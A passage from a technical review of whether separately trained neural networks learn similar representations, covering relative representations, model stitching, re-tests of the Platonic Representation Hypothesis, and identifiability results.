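Networks A and B differ only by a rotation, so no connector would be needed if both represented inputs in a way that rotation doesn't affect. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues do this in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022), using a set of reference inputs called anchors. They replace each input's activation vector with a list of its cosine similarities to the anchors' activation vectors, meaning the cosines of the angles between them.

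For example, the anchors could be the dog by day and the car by day. In network A, the dog at night is at right angles to the first anchor and points directly away from the second, so its relative representation is (0, −1). In network B it is also (0, −1), so a classifier trained on A's relative representations would work on B's without further training. In network C the same photograph becomes (0.98, −1), because rotation and uniform scaling leave relative representations unchanged but stretching a single neuron does not.

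Moschella and colleagues applied this to two collections of English word vectors trained on different texts, using 300 anchors. The conversion raised the average cosine similarity between a word's two vectors from 0.01 to 0.86. They then trained a classifier on top of an English language model to tell positive from negative product reviews and, without retraining it, attached it to models for other languages. The anchors were English reviews and their machine translations. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100, was 90 in English, 83 in Spanish, 78 in French and 66 in Japanese. With ordinary activations, the three non-English scores were between 44 and 54.

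The losses were larger on harder tasks. On ImageNet, classifiers with relative representations scored between 73 and 82 with the image model they were trained on, and between 31 and 62 with a different one. The scores with a different model are far better than chance, but much too low for the representations to count as interchangeable. The method also requires both networks to process the same anchors, or matching ones such as translated reviews, and the classifier must be trained on relative representations from the start.

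### Translation without paired examples

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed the need for matching inputs but again required a trained translator. It used text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into one vector. Its method, vec2vec, is trained on a million vectors from each of two models, with no passage embedded by both.

With no pairs, the translator can use only the shape of each cloud of vectors. The worked example is too symmetrical for this, because the four photographs form a square in both A and B. There are eight ways to lay one square on the other, and only one of them matches every photograph to itself. The method can work only if real clouds are irregular enough to fit together in only one way, and if different models produce clouds of nearly the same shape.

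Vec2vec converts vectors from both models into a shared space and from there into either model's format. Its training combines four pressures:

- A second network tries to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator learns to fool it.
- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own format should be unchanged.
- A vector translated into the other model's format and back should also be unchanged.
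- The dot products between vectors should be the same before and after translation.

Jha and colleagues tested the translator on new passages by checking whether the translated vector was closer to the correct passage's vector than to those of 8,191 others. Across 20 translations between five models, it was correct 82 to 100 per cent of the time. Six of those translations were between models built on the same language model, BERT, and their untranslated vectors already matched at least 99 per cent of the time. The other 14 are better evidence of a shared shape, because without translation their vectors never matched.

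The translator was trained on Wikipedia text and worked less well on other text. On medical records, it succeeded between 1 and 60 per cent of the time when the two models were built on different language models. Translating into the text vectors of CLIP, a model trained on images and text, succeeded at most 35 per cent of the time, and translating out of them at most 72 per cent. One translator's accuracy fell from 92 to 81 per cent with 50,000 vectors from one of the two models instead of a million, and to 1 per cent with 10,000. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

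Jha and colleagues see the results as support for a strong form of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. This form holds that networks with the same objective and type of data converge so closely that researchers can learn to translate between them without any paired examples. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) caution in *Back into Plato's Cave* that successful mappings between images and text come from restricted settings.

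### Stitching networks that plan

Most stitching experiments use classifiers, which only have to choose a label. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested whether stitched world models can still be used for planning. A world model predicts how an environment will change after an action, so that a planner can try out actions in simulation. In theirs, a frozen vision model described each video frame, and a six-layer Transformer, the predictor, was trained to predict the description of the next frame.

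One study trained predictors on top of three vision models with different training methods, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE. It then joined the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another and trained only small adapters. The planner used the stitched model to simulate five steps ahead, feeding each prediction back in as the next input. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed in two simulated environments, PointMaze and Wall.

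| First three layers | Last three layers | PointMaze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90 | 62 |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76 | 64 |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84 | 42 |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88 | 50 |
| MAE | DINOv2 | 74 | 2 |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72 | 0 |

Unstitched, the DINOv2 and SigLIP models completed every PointMaze task. In Wall, DINOv2 completed 90 per cent of tasks and SigLIP 86 per cent. MAE was the weakest of the three in both environments. Planning still worked fairly well after stitching in PointMaze, but in Wall even the best combinations lost over 20 percentage points. The depth of the join also mattered in Wall, where joining DINOv2 to SigLIP after one layer gave only 30 per cent success.

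The researchers left out a fourth vision model, a convolutional ResNet, because its features did not fit the predictor's input format, which divides an image into patches. They therefore did not test whether convolutional and Transformer-based world models can be stitched together. Nearest-neighbour overlap suggests that the two kinds differ, since the ResNet-based predictor remained the least similar to the others during training. The adapters were also two-layer networks, which are more powerful than the linear connectors in most earlier work, although the combinations that began with MAE still failed in Wall.

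### Stitches that join unlike networks

In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that in small ResNets they could connect a late layer of the sender to a much earlier layer of the receiver and still get high accuracy. The receiver's next layer had never processed anything like those activations. They suggested that the connector was producing some other input that happened to give the right answers, without recreating the receiver's usual input.

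In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) tested this by controlling what information each network learned. They trained one image classifier to recognise handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and another to recognise the background colour and ignore the digit. They then stitched the colour network's early layers to the digit network's later layers, using images in which each digit always had the same background colour. At every layer they tried, the hybrid was more accurate than the digit network alone.

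The four photographs show how this can happen. Suppose the sender responds only to f₁ (dog or car) and the receiver's back sorts photographs by f₂ (day or night). If the test set contains only dogs by day and cars at night, f₁ and f₂ have the same value for every photograph, so a connector that supplies f₁ in place of f₂ lets the stitched network label them all correctly. But the network would label a dog at night as day.

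The digit might still have left some trace in the colour network. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues trained the sender and the connector on plain coloured squares, and tested the hybrid on them too. The receiver, trained on greyscale digits, was 99 per cent accurate on its own task. The hybrid sorted the colours with 100 per cent accuracy at every layer, so the receiver's later layers were sorting colours.

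They also replaced the sender with random points clustered around one random centre per class. A linear connector can send any set of centres to any targets, provided that no centre is a weighted sum of the others, so it can move each cluster to where the receiver gives it the right label. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the sender's data for this test on a 50-layer ImageNet classifier and for stitches between real networks. The birdsong network classifies recordings converted into images. The shape-trained network learned from pictures with altered textures, which forced it to rely on shape.

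| Sender and receiver | Cut before block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Final layer | Receiver's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters into ImageNet network | 5 | 4 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76 |
| ImageNet network into birdsong network | 15 | 19 | 25 | 46 | 76 | 88 | 78 |
| ImageNet network into shape-trained network | 58 | 59 | 62 | 65 | 70 | 74 | 60 |
| Shape-trained network into ImageNet network | 11 | 11 | 18 | 30 | 45 | 49 | 76 |

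Smith and colleagues argue that these stitches worked mostly because the sender's activations already formed well-separated clusters, regardless of what the clusters represented. Accuracy fell when the researchers scattered the random points more widely.

Their experiments also weaken the claim that stitching can show which network has the better representations. Putting the colour network's front layers into the digit network raised accuracy, but at some layers so did the reverse, and the two networks cannot each have better representations than the other. Stitching the digit network to itself also raised its accuracy, so the connector was doing more than translating between representations.

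### What a working stitch establishes

A working stitch shows that a simple map can turn the sender's activations into something the receiver's later layers can use to get the right answers on the test inputs, but the two networks may still respond to different things in those inputs. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) bounds a stitched network's error using the agreement between the two networks' kernels, but the bound does not imply that the kernels are similar whenever the error is low.

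The evidence for the Anna Karenina scenario is therefore weakest in the deepest layers. Any accurate classifier separates its classes well in those layers, so two such networks should stitch easily even if they rely on different cues. Clustering is a less likely explanation for early layers, where the classes still overlap. The random clusters also failed in the first two blocks of the ImageNet network, though Smith and colleagues think longer training might have changed that. However, early layers are also weaker evidence because the penalty for using an untrained front is smaller there. Planning with stitched world models is harder to explain by clustering, because the model has to predict a whole future state and then build on its own prediction.

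One remedy is to train the connector to reproduce the receiver's own activations instead of the correct answers, as *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends. Lenc and Vedaldi had already found that these two aims can conflict. They trained maps to undo the effect of flipping an image upside down. From the third layer on, maps trained on the labels gave fewer classification errors but reproduced the activations less closely than maps trained on the activations. Matching activations can also be too strict, because it penalises differences that the receiver's later layers ignore.

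Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, change the training images instead. For each image, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations are almost the same as for the original. They train the connector on these artificial images, with the receiver's own responses as the target, and then test it on ordinary images. If the receiver relies on something the sender ignores, it will respond differently to the original and the artificial image, so the connector learns the wrong translation and the test score falls. The method distinguished networks that relied on different cues but looked alike under ordinary stitching. They also found less similarity than earlier stitching studies had between ordinary image classifiers and ones trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered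 slightly to cause mistakes.

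## Evidence that larger models converge, and how it held up

Stitching and similarity scores describe how alike two particular networks are. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims that networks become more alike as they grow and take on more tasks, even when one has learned only from pictures and the other only from text. Several groups re-tested the evidence in 2026 and found that vision and language models do share structure, but most of it is coarse. Two models of the same kind agree far more closely.

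### What the hypothesis claims

Huh and colleagues treat the world as a stream of events that networks learn about only through records such as photographs and sentences. To model its records well, a network has to capture which events tend to occur together. The same events underlie both photographs and text, so a network trained on one and a network trained on the other should end up with the same representation if both are large enough and learn from enough data. The Platonic representation hypothesis is named after Plato's cave, whose prisoners know real objects only by their shadows on a wall.

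Huh and colleagues define a representation by its kernel, so two networks have fully converged only when they agree on the similarity of every pair of inputs. Their main experiments measured agreement on nearest neighbours, which is a much weaker condition.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" doesn't predict that every network will converge. A system that only predicts protein structures may do best with shortcuts that don't help with other tasks, so the claim covers networks trained to do many things well. The paper also notes that robotics has no standard way of representing the world yet, partly because slow and expensive hardware limits the training data.

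### Vision models compared with one another

In their first experiment, Huh and colleagues measured the general capability of 78 existing vision models. They trained linear probes on each model's features for 19 image-classification tasks, and counted a task as solved if the model reached at least 80 per cent of the best score among the 78. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved and computed the average neighbour overlap within each group on photographs of places from the Places-365 dataset.

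Huh and colleagues found that models that solved more tasks had more similar representations, while weaker models varied more.

The choice of models makes the result harder to interpret. Only 17 of the 78 were Transformers. The other 61 were ResNets, of which one was untrained and 49 were small models trained with the same method on different image datasets, many of them synthetic. Some of the weak models probably performed poorly because they were trained on synthetic images, which may also be why they differed from one another. The experiment also compared different models at one point in time instead of following a single family as it grew.

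### Language models compared with vision models

In the second experiment, Huh and colleagues tested the more surprising part of the hypothesis by comparing language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and the vision models varied in size and training method.

The researchers represented each input with one vector at every layer of a model. For language models, they averaged the activations over all the tokens in the caption. For vision models, they used the class token, a vector that combines information from the whole image. They clipped unusually large activations, which Transformers tend to develop in a few neurons, and scaled every vector to the same length. Then they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

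Overlap rose roughly linearly with the language model's ability to predict web text, and was higher for better vision models. Language models that overlapped more with DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels or text, did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. CLIP, whose training included text, overlapped most with the language models. Fine-tuning CLIP to classify images lowered its overlap, so narrower training can undo some of the similarity.

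The highest overlap was 0.16 out of 1, meaning that an image and its caption shared on average 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 for unrelated models. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a sign of major differences.

They did test one possible cause, that a caption leaves out most of what a picture shows. They took a set of images with very detailed descriptions and had a language model shorten each description to various lengths. The longer descriptions gave higher overlap.

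### Correcting for the size of the models

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using their calibration to remove the effects of width and depth. For each measure, they calculated the correlation between the score and the language model's capability, before and after calibration.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
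|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKA restricted to shared neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

The trend weakened by about half for measures that use all the distances and barely changed for measures based on close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to inputs very close together, which showed no agreement after calibration. The models' representations were similar in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart those neighbours were.

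Gröger and colleagues proposed replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. This is a weaker claim, because two networks with identical distances must also have identical neighbours, but networks with identical neighbours can have different distances. They describe it as a refinement and don't claim to have refuted the original.

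The same pattern appeared in comparisons of language models with video models. Calibrated CKA showed no trend. Neighbour overlap rose with language ability, but only for the two largest video models. The smaller video models seemed to limit the overlap however good the language model was.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, question whether the loss of the CKA trend is real. Gröger and colleagues calibrated the highest score over all pairs of layers. This is a valid test of whether two models are related at all, but it can distort how strongly related they seem, because the chance level of CKA is highest in the layers with the most effective dimensions, so those layers set the threshold even when the highest real score comes from other layers.

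Suppose one pair of layers has a CKA of 0.40 and a chance level of 0.10, while another has a chance level of 0.28 and little real similarity. The highest score is 0.40 and the threshold is about 0.28, so the calibrated score is 0.12/0.72, or 0.17. In a larger model, the second pair's chance level might rise to 0.38. The calibrated score would then fall to 0.02/0.62, or 0.03, even if the first pair were just as similar as before.

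Shi and colleagues looked for this effect in four families of language models. They measured each trend as the rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision models, so 1 means CKA always rises with size.

| Language-model family | Size range (parameters) | Trend in highest CKA, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
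| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the chance threshold grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score grew faster than the threshold, and calibration left the trend almost unchanged. When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, calibrated CKA kept the direction of its trend in all four families. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question.

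Their own results give reasons for caution about this rescue. They had predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but it reversed the trend to −0.88. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families each include only three sizes, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. The trends also depended heavily on how the vectors were prepared. In the middle layers of BLOOMZ, they were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap with the clipping of large activations that Huh and colleagues had used, but −1.00 and −0.92 without it. Clipping affected neighbour overlap as much as CKA, and a trend that changes sign with a preprocessing step is weak evidence either way.

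### Enlarging the comparison set

Koepke and colleagues tested the neighbour overlap itself. With only 1,024 captions, a caption's nearest neighbour may not be very close, and two models can pick the same one because nothing better is available. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers searched for neighbours of the original 1,024 image-caption pairs among up to a million Wikipedia pairs, and then 15 million pairs from the web.

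As the set grew, both models found closer neighbours, but different ones. For a photograph of a car, the vision model might find a car in the same pose, while the language model might find a caption about the same type of car in any pose. For DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, the overlap fell from 0.135 to 0.008 at k = 10 and from 0.058 to 0.001 at k = 1. Many of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the filter had missed.

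An overlap of 0.008 is still thousands of times the chance level for 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues argue that beating chance isn't enough to show convergence, because networks with the same representation would agree on each item's neighbours at every scale.

They checked several other explanations for the fall. It persisted when they chose the best layers again at each size, used larger models or models from other families, or replaced the Wikipedia captions with detailed descriptions of about 500 words, though the descriptions raised the overlap at every size. Smaller tests with video and audio models showed the same fall.

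The overlap stayed stable when k, the number of neighbours compared, was kept at 1 per cent of the set. With 15 million items, that is the nearest 150,000, so the comparison mostly tests whether the models group things into the same broad categories. The original experiment compared 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, which is also about 1 per cent. Koepke and colleagues therefore argue that the "local" agreement Gröger and colleagues found was coarse too.

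Shi and colleagues explain the fall in similar terms but draw a milder conclusion. With k fixed at ten, a larger set places the nearest neighbours closer to the query, so the test compares the models over shorter distances. Two models keep the same neighbours only if their disagreements shrink with those distances. If one model separates inputs that the other places almost on top of each other, the overlap should fall towards zero. Models could easily differ in this way on two photographs that look quite different but have nearly the same caption.

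They measured how quickly the overlap fell for different kinds of pairs, using sets of 256 to 16,384 images with k = 10. The last column is calculated from the median rate of decline.

| Pair of models | Rate of decline (power of set size) | Share of overlap left after a 64-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs of Pythia-410M with different seeds | −0.01 | about 96% |
| Two vision models | −0.21 | about 42% |
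| A vision and a language model | −0.57 | about 9% |
| Unrelated models | −1.00 | about 2% |

The fall comes partly from the scale of the test, as Shi and colleagues say, but the same change of scale hardly affected the two Pythia runs. Vision and language models really do disagree about which inputs are most alike when there are enough inputs to choose from.

The measure alone can cause part of the fall in such tests. When Koepke and colleagues gave each image several captions, or each caption several images, the vision model's nearest neighbours tended to be images that shared a caption, while the language model's were captions of other images. The overlap at k = 10 fell from about 0.12 to about 0.01, but CKA and RSA on the same data stayed almost constant. Koepke and colleagues treat this result as a limitation of the neighbour test rather than evidence of disagreement.

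### Whether the trend has continued

The hypothesis predicts that better language models will overlap more with vision models, and models released since 2024 can test this directly. Koepke and colleagues evaluated 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs. They fitted a line to the models Huh and colleagues used, then checked how well it predicted the overlap of newer models that beat the strongest original model on at least one benchmark.

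The predictions' R² would be 1 if they were perfect and 0 if they were no better than assuming that every new model has the average overlap. Against tests of science questions, mathematics, general knowledge and logic, R² ranged from −1.75 to −0.58, so the old trend line predicted worse than assuming the average. Overlap with DINOv2 had levelled off. The result was the same without post-trained models, such as chat assistants. Against two benchmarks closer to predicting text, the trend continued in part, with R² values of 0.30 and 0.49.

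The levelling off may not come from the language models. Koepke and colleagues held the vision model fixed, although they saw the same plateau with all four sizes of DINOv2. The Wikipedia captions may also be a limit, because a short caption gives even a very good language model little to work with. Two language models from different families agreed less on those captions (a rank correlation between their distances of 0.75) than on detailed descriptions (0.92 or more). To test the prediction properly, researchers would need to improve the vision models, the language models and the descriptions together.

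The trend also depends on how large k is relative to the dataset. With a million pairs and k = 10, better language models no longer overlapped more with DINOv2. When k was 1 per cent of the set, the trend returned and largely matched the original one. Agreement therefore rises with ability only for broad groupings, at least up to the models of 2024.

### Neighbours, spanning trees and distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier tests confused two distinctions. Neighbour overlap checks which items are related, but only among close ones, while CKA compares numerical similarities across all items. A difference between their results could come from either distinction. Separating the two requires a measure that covers the whole set but ignores exact distances.

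You et al. used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the items with the smallest total length. A tree over 1,024 items has 1,023 links, some of which must connect distant groups. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common. On the 204 pairs of models from the earlier study, tree overlap remained above chance for every pair after calibration and generally rose with model size. It also followed neighbour overlap closely, with a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. You et al. conclude that models converge on which items are related, both locally and across the whole set.

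They then made both scores stricter by weighting each shared link by exp(−|log a − log b|/τ), where a and b are its lengths in the two models, each divided by that model's 90th-percentile distance. The smaller τ is, the more closely the lengths must agree. The table shows how much of the original score remained and the weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10 per cent.

| τ | Weight for a 10% difference in length | Neighbour score left | Tree score left |
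|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores had to fall, since a smaller τ lowers every weight. More informatively, the rise with model size also flattened as the test became stricter, for both neighbours and trees. You and colleagues found the same weakening when they paired video models with language models. Agreement on distances is thus the least supported part of the Platonic claim.

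Overlap between spanning trees is weaker evidence for global convergence than it first appears, because a spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88 per cent of those shared by vision and language models, so tree overlap mostly repeats the nearest-neighbour result. The remaining shared links, which join separate groups, exceeded chance in nearly all model pairs, but whether their number grows with model size is unresolved.

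Shi and colleagues arrange all these tests by strictness. If two models have the same distances up to a constant factor, they also rank all pairs of items in the same order from closest to farthest. If they have the same order, they have the same neighbours and the same spanning tree. Neither neighbours nor trees determine the other, so the tests form a branching structure called a lattice. The Platonic hypothesis makes a claim at the strictest level, but its original evidence comes from one of the least strict tests. Shi and colleagues propose that studies of the same models reached conflicting conclusions because they used different tests in the lattice.

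Vision and language models differ in how they rank pairs of items by distance, as well as in the scale they use. Shi and colleagues tested this by fitting curves that convert one model's squared distances into the other's. If two models ranked all pairs identically and differed only in scale, some rising curve would convert the distances exactly. Allowing any rising curve instead of a straight line explained only about a tenth of a per cent more of the mismatch, or less, for the typical pair of models.

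To locate the difference, Koepke and colleagues used RSA and CKA to compare vision and language models on labelled ImageNet photographs and long written descriptions of them. They used the agreement between two vision models as a ceiling. Vision and language models reached 83 to 92 per cent of the ceiling on CKA but only 51 to 58 per cent on RSA, which gives equal weight to the ordering of every pair. Longer descriptions increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the descriptions explains only part of the gap.

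They then kept only the strongest principal components of each representation. The rank correlation between the vision and language models' distances was 0.75 with three components and 0.55 with all of them. Each weaker component helped recover the ordering of distances in its own model's full representation, so these components weren't noise, but they differed between the two models. For two vision models or two language models, adding the weaker components lowered agreement by at most 0.02.

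Koepke and colleagues describe this as agreement on the coarse layout of the world but not on fine detail, and borrow the biologist von Uexküll's word *Umwelt*, the world as one species perceives it. One of their results fits this description less well, because the gap doesn't simply widen as the comparison becomes finer. When they compared only photographs within the same class, such as different pictures of one breed of dog, vision and language models reached 77 to 85 per cent of the ceiling, more than over all pairs.

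### Two models of the same kind

Most of these results compare a vision model with a language model, which receive different information about the same thing. Two language models can be given the same text, so differences between their representations can't come from missing information. Similarity between language models matters most to anyone who wants to apply findings from one to another.

Koepke and colleagues also tested pairs of models of the same kind, either two language models or two vision models, to check that enlarging the set of items didn't lower the scores by itself. Two OpenLLaMA models, with 3 and 13 billion parameters, agreed on an item's single nearest neighbour 59 to 62 per cent of the time at every set size up to a million items. Two sizes of DINOv2 agreed 35 to 45 per cent of the time. Over the same range of set sizes, neighbour overlap fell by at most a factor of two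 for pairs of the same kind, compared with a factor of about fifty for a vision model paired with a language model.

These figures come from models of the same family, which share a developer and much of their training recipe. DINOv2 and CLIP, two vision models trained with different methods, overlapped less, but their overlap also held up much better than the overlap between vision and language models.

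The best evidence that language models from different families converge is the ImageNet test. Six language models read the long descriptions, and the researchers compared how the models ordered photographs within each class. Rank correlations between models from different families were 0.94 to 0.98. By this measure, language models from different developers agree even on fine distinctions, and more closely than vision models from different families do.

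All the texts described pictures, so this result shows agreement about things like dogs and cars but provides little evidence about abstract ideas such as fairness or ownership. The models also read the same words, so ruling out agreement that comes from the text alone would require a comparison with untrained models, as with sparse autoencoders.

High agreement between language models also doesn't show that agreement grows as models improve. The 2026 re-tests mostly tracked whether vision models and language models become more similar to each other as they improve. For models of the same kind, the evidence on whether similarity rises with ability comes mainly from the 78 vision models, with their uneven mix of training data, and from older studies of wide image classifiers, which had mixed results.

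### Separate runs of the same recipe

Shi and colleagues also studied which kinds of agreement arise reliably across separate training runs. Pretrained language models are too expensive to train hundreds of times, so most of their thousands of runs used two very simple models whose behaviour they could also work out mathematically.

The first was a linear autoencoder, which compresses an input into a few numbers with one matrix and rebuilds it with another. Many different representations reconstruct the input equally well, because the second matrix can cancel any invertible change to the first. Shi and colleagues proved that, under an idealised form of gradient descent, the starting weights determine which of these representations a run reaches, and that more data doesn't remove the differences between runs. In their experiment, none of the 48 pairs of runs trained with plain gradient descent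 reached agreement on neighbours, distances or CKA at any finite amount of data. With weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, pairs agreed reliably from 4,096 examples upwards.

The other model learned which items tend to occur together, using either InfoNCE or the spectral contrastive loss as its training objective. Both reward a network for placing related items close together and unrelated ones far apart, but they use different formulas. Mathematically, both should learn the same order of distances but stretch them differently. With up to about 270 million examples, no pair of runs trained on different objectives had exactly the same order of distances among eight test inputs. With about 17 billion, 94 of 96 pairs did. Even with a trillion examples, the distances themselves differed in every pair.

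Shi and colleagues then trained real image classifiers and feature extractors on CIFAR-5m, a set of small images, and several predictions failed. They had expected runs without weight decay to disagree about neighbours, but with 250,000 images all 96 pairs agreed within the limit set in advance. They had expected runs with the two contrastive objectives to agree about neighbours, but with 500,000 images all 64 pairs disagreed. Stretching one network's distances to fit the other's removed only 15 per cent of the mismatch left by a straight-line fit.

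The simple models are therefore more useful for showing what can happen than for predicting how large networks will behave. In these models, more data does not always make two runs' representations more similar, and an ordinary setting such as weight decay can matter more than the number of examples. In the CIFAR-5m networks, changing the objective made two runs' representations differ more than changing the seed did.

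### Which claims survive

The table separates the level of agreement from the claim that it rises with ability.

| Claim | A vision model and a language model | Two models of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| They group things into the same broad categories | Supported, well above chance in every re-test | Supported |
| They agree on the closest neighbours in a large set | Not supported, since overlap falls to about 0.01 | Supported for models of one family, with lower overlap between vision families |
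| They agree on the ordering of all distances | Partly, at 51 to 58% of the ceiling | Strongly supported for language models reading the same descriptions of pictures |
| They become more alike as they improve | Supported for broad categories up to about 2024, then levelling off on most benchmarks | Plausible, but tested mainly on vision models |

There is little evidence so far for the strong form of the Platonic hypothesis, in which a vision model and a language model come to assign the same similarity to every pair of things. Considerable evidence supports the weaker claim that language models from different developers arrange their representations of familiar, concrete things in much the same way.

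## Why separately trained networks might come to agree

Language models from different developers arrange familiar things in nearly the same way, whereas vision models and language models agree mainly on broad groupings. A good explanation of convergence has to account for both results. It also has to explain why networks converge when equal performance doesn't require similar representations. Networks C and D from the worked example can perform equally well, yet their CKA is 0.02.

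### Three proposed pressures

Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures that could push networks towards one representation: many tasks, large capacity and a bias towards simplicity.

Each task rules out some representations, so fewer remain as the number of tasks grows. Huh and colleagues count next-word prediction as many tasks in one, so this constraint should be strong for language models. A network that tells dogs from cars needs f₁, and one that also tells day from night needs f₂. But networks A, B, C and D can all do both of these tasks. Adding tasks determines which quantities a layer must contain, but not how strongly it represents each one. The argument therefore explains the kind of similarity CCA measures better than it explains agreement on distances.

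The capacity argument assumes that there is a single best representation. Small networks may be unable to reach it, and may miss it in different ways. Larger networks can express more functions, so they are more likely to come close to it and therefore to each other. But if several representations are equally good, extra capacity doesn't make networks more likely to settle on the same one. The evidence from image classifiers is also mixed. Wider networks were more alike until they became so large for their data that some of their layers learned representations specific to each run.

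A bias toward simple solutions may partly explain why separately trained networks converge. A very large network could fit its data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple fits, and Huh and colleagues propose that this tendency strengthens with network size. Some of the bias comes from deliberate penalties such as weight decay, and some arises without them. On a narrow task, however, the simplest solution may be a shortcut that is useless elsewhere, so the same bias could make specialised systems less alike.

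Huh and colleagues exempt special-purpose systems from their claim for this reason. A second exception concerns information that only one kind of data carries. Language may not convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and a picture can hardly convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". Greater capacity or simplicity cannot supply information that the training data lack. Huh and colleagues suggest that the information two inputs share limits how similar their representations can be. The coarse agreement between vision and language models is consistent with such a limit, although longer descriptions closed only part of the gap.

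### What identical predictions determine

For one large family of models, a theorem makes the idea that tasks constrain representations exact. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied networks that turn an input x into a vector f(x) at their last hidden layer and hold another vector g(y) for every possible output y. The probability of an output is

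p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. The family includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, for which x is the text so far and y the next token, as well as BERT and many image classifiers.

Suppose two such networks, (f, g) and (f′, g′), give every output the same probability for every input. Their representations then have to match up to an invertible linear map:

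1. Pick two outputs, y₁ and y₂, and divide their probabilities. The denominators cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₂)).
2. The second network gives the same ratio, so f′(x)·(g′(y₁) − g′(y₂)) is the same number.
3. Repeat this for M pairs of outputs, where M is the number of neurons in the layer. Write the M difference vectors of each network as the columns of matrices L and L′. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every input.
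4. If both matrices are invertible, f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀf(x). The matrix in front of f(x) doesn't depend on x, so one linear map converts every input's representation.

Step 4 needs M independent difference vectors, and therefore at least M + 1 possible outputs. GPT-2 easily meets this condition, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer neurons per layer. A classifier with ten classes and 64 neurons in the layer before its output doesn't meet it, because its outputs give only nine independent differences and so constrain at most nine of 64 directions. This may be why the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Kornblith and colleagues compared shared only about ten dimensions in that layer.

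Roeder and colleagues also found that real networks came closer to being linear maps of one another with more data, more capacity and longer training. But networks that are linear maps of one another, such as A, C and D, can still differ greatly, so the theorem cannot explain why networks would agree on distances or neighbours. It also covers only the last hidden layer and requires identical predictions, which separately trained networks never quite make.

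### Why nearly identical predictions are not enough

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the result can fail completely when the predictions are only almost the same. In their construction with two neurons, the output vectors g(y) are spokes of a wheel, all of length ρ, and each input's vector f(x) points closest to the spoke of its correct label. A second network has the same spokes in a different order, and each cluster of inputs moves with its spoke.

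Both networks give every input the same most likely label, but their second most likely labels differ. In one network the spoke next to "cat" might be "dog", and in the other "ship". As the spokes get longer, the probability of every label except the top one shrinks towards zero, so the two networks' predictions become almost identical even though their representations don't change.

Nielsen and colleagues measured the gap between the predictions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. As they increased ρ from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001. So two classifiers can both get arbitrarily close to a perfect training score, on data with one correct label per input, and still have representations that no linear map relates.

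Nielsen and colleagues saw something similar in ordinary training, using CIFAR-10 image classifiers with only two neurons in the last hidden layer. Two of the networks had almost the same error on new images, but the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships in one and between cars and horses in the other. The mean canonical correlation between the two networks was 0.55. Despite their similar error, their predictions differed more than those of any pair in the constructed series, with a KL divergence of about 1.1.

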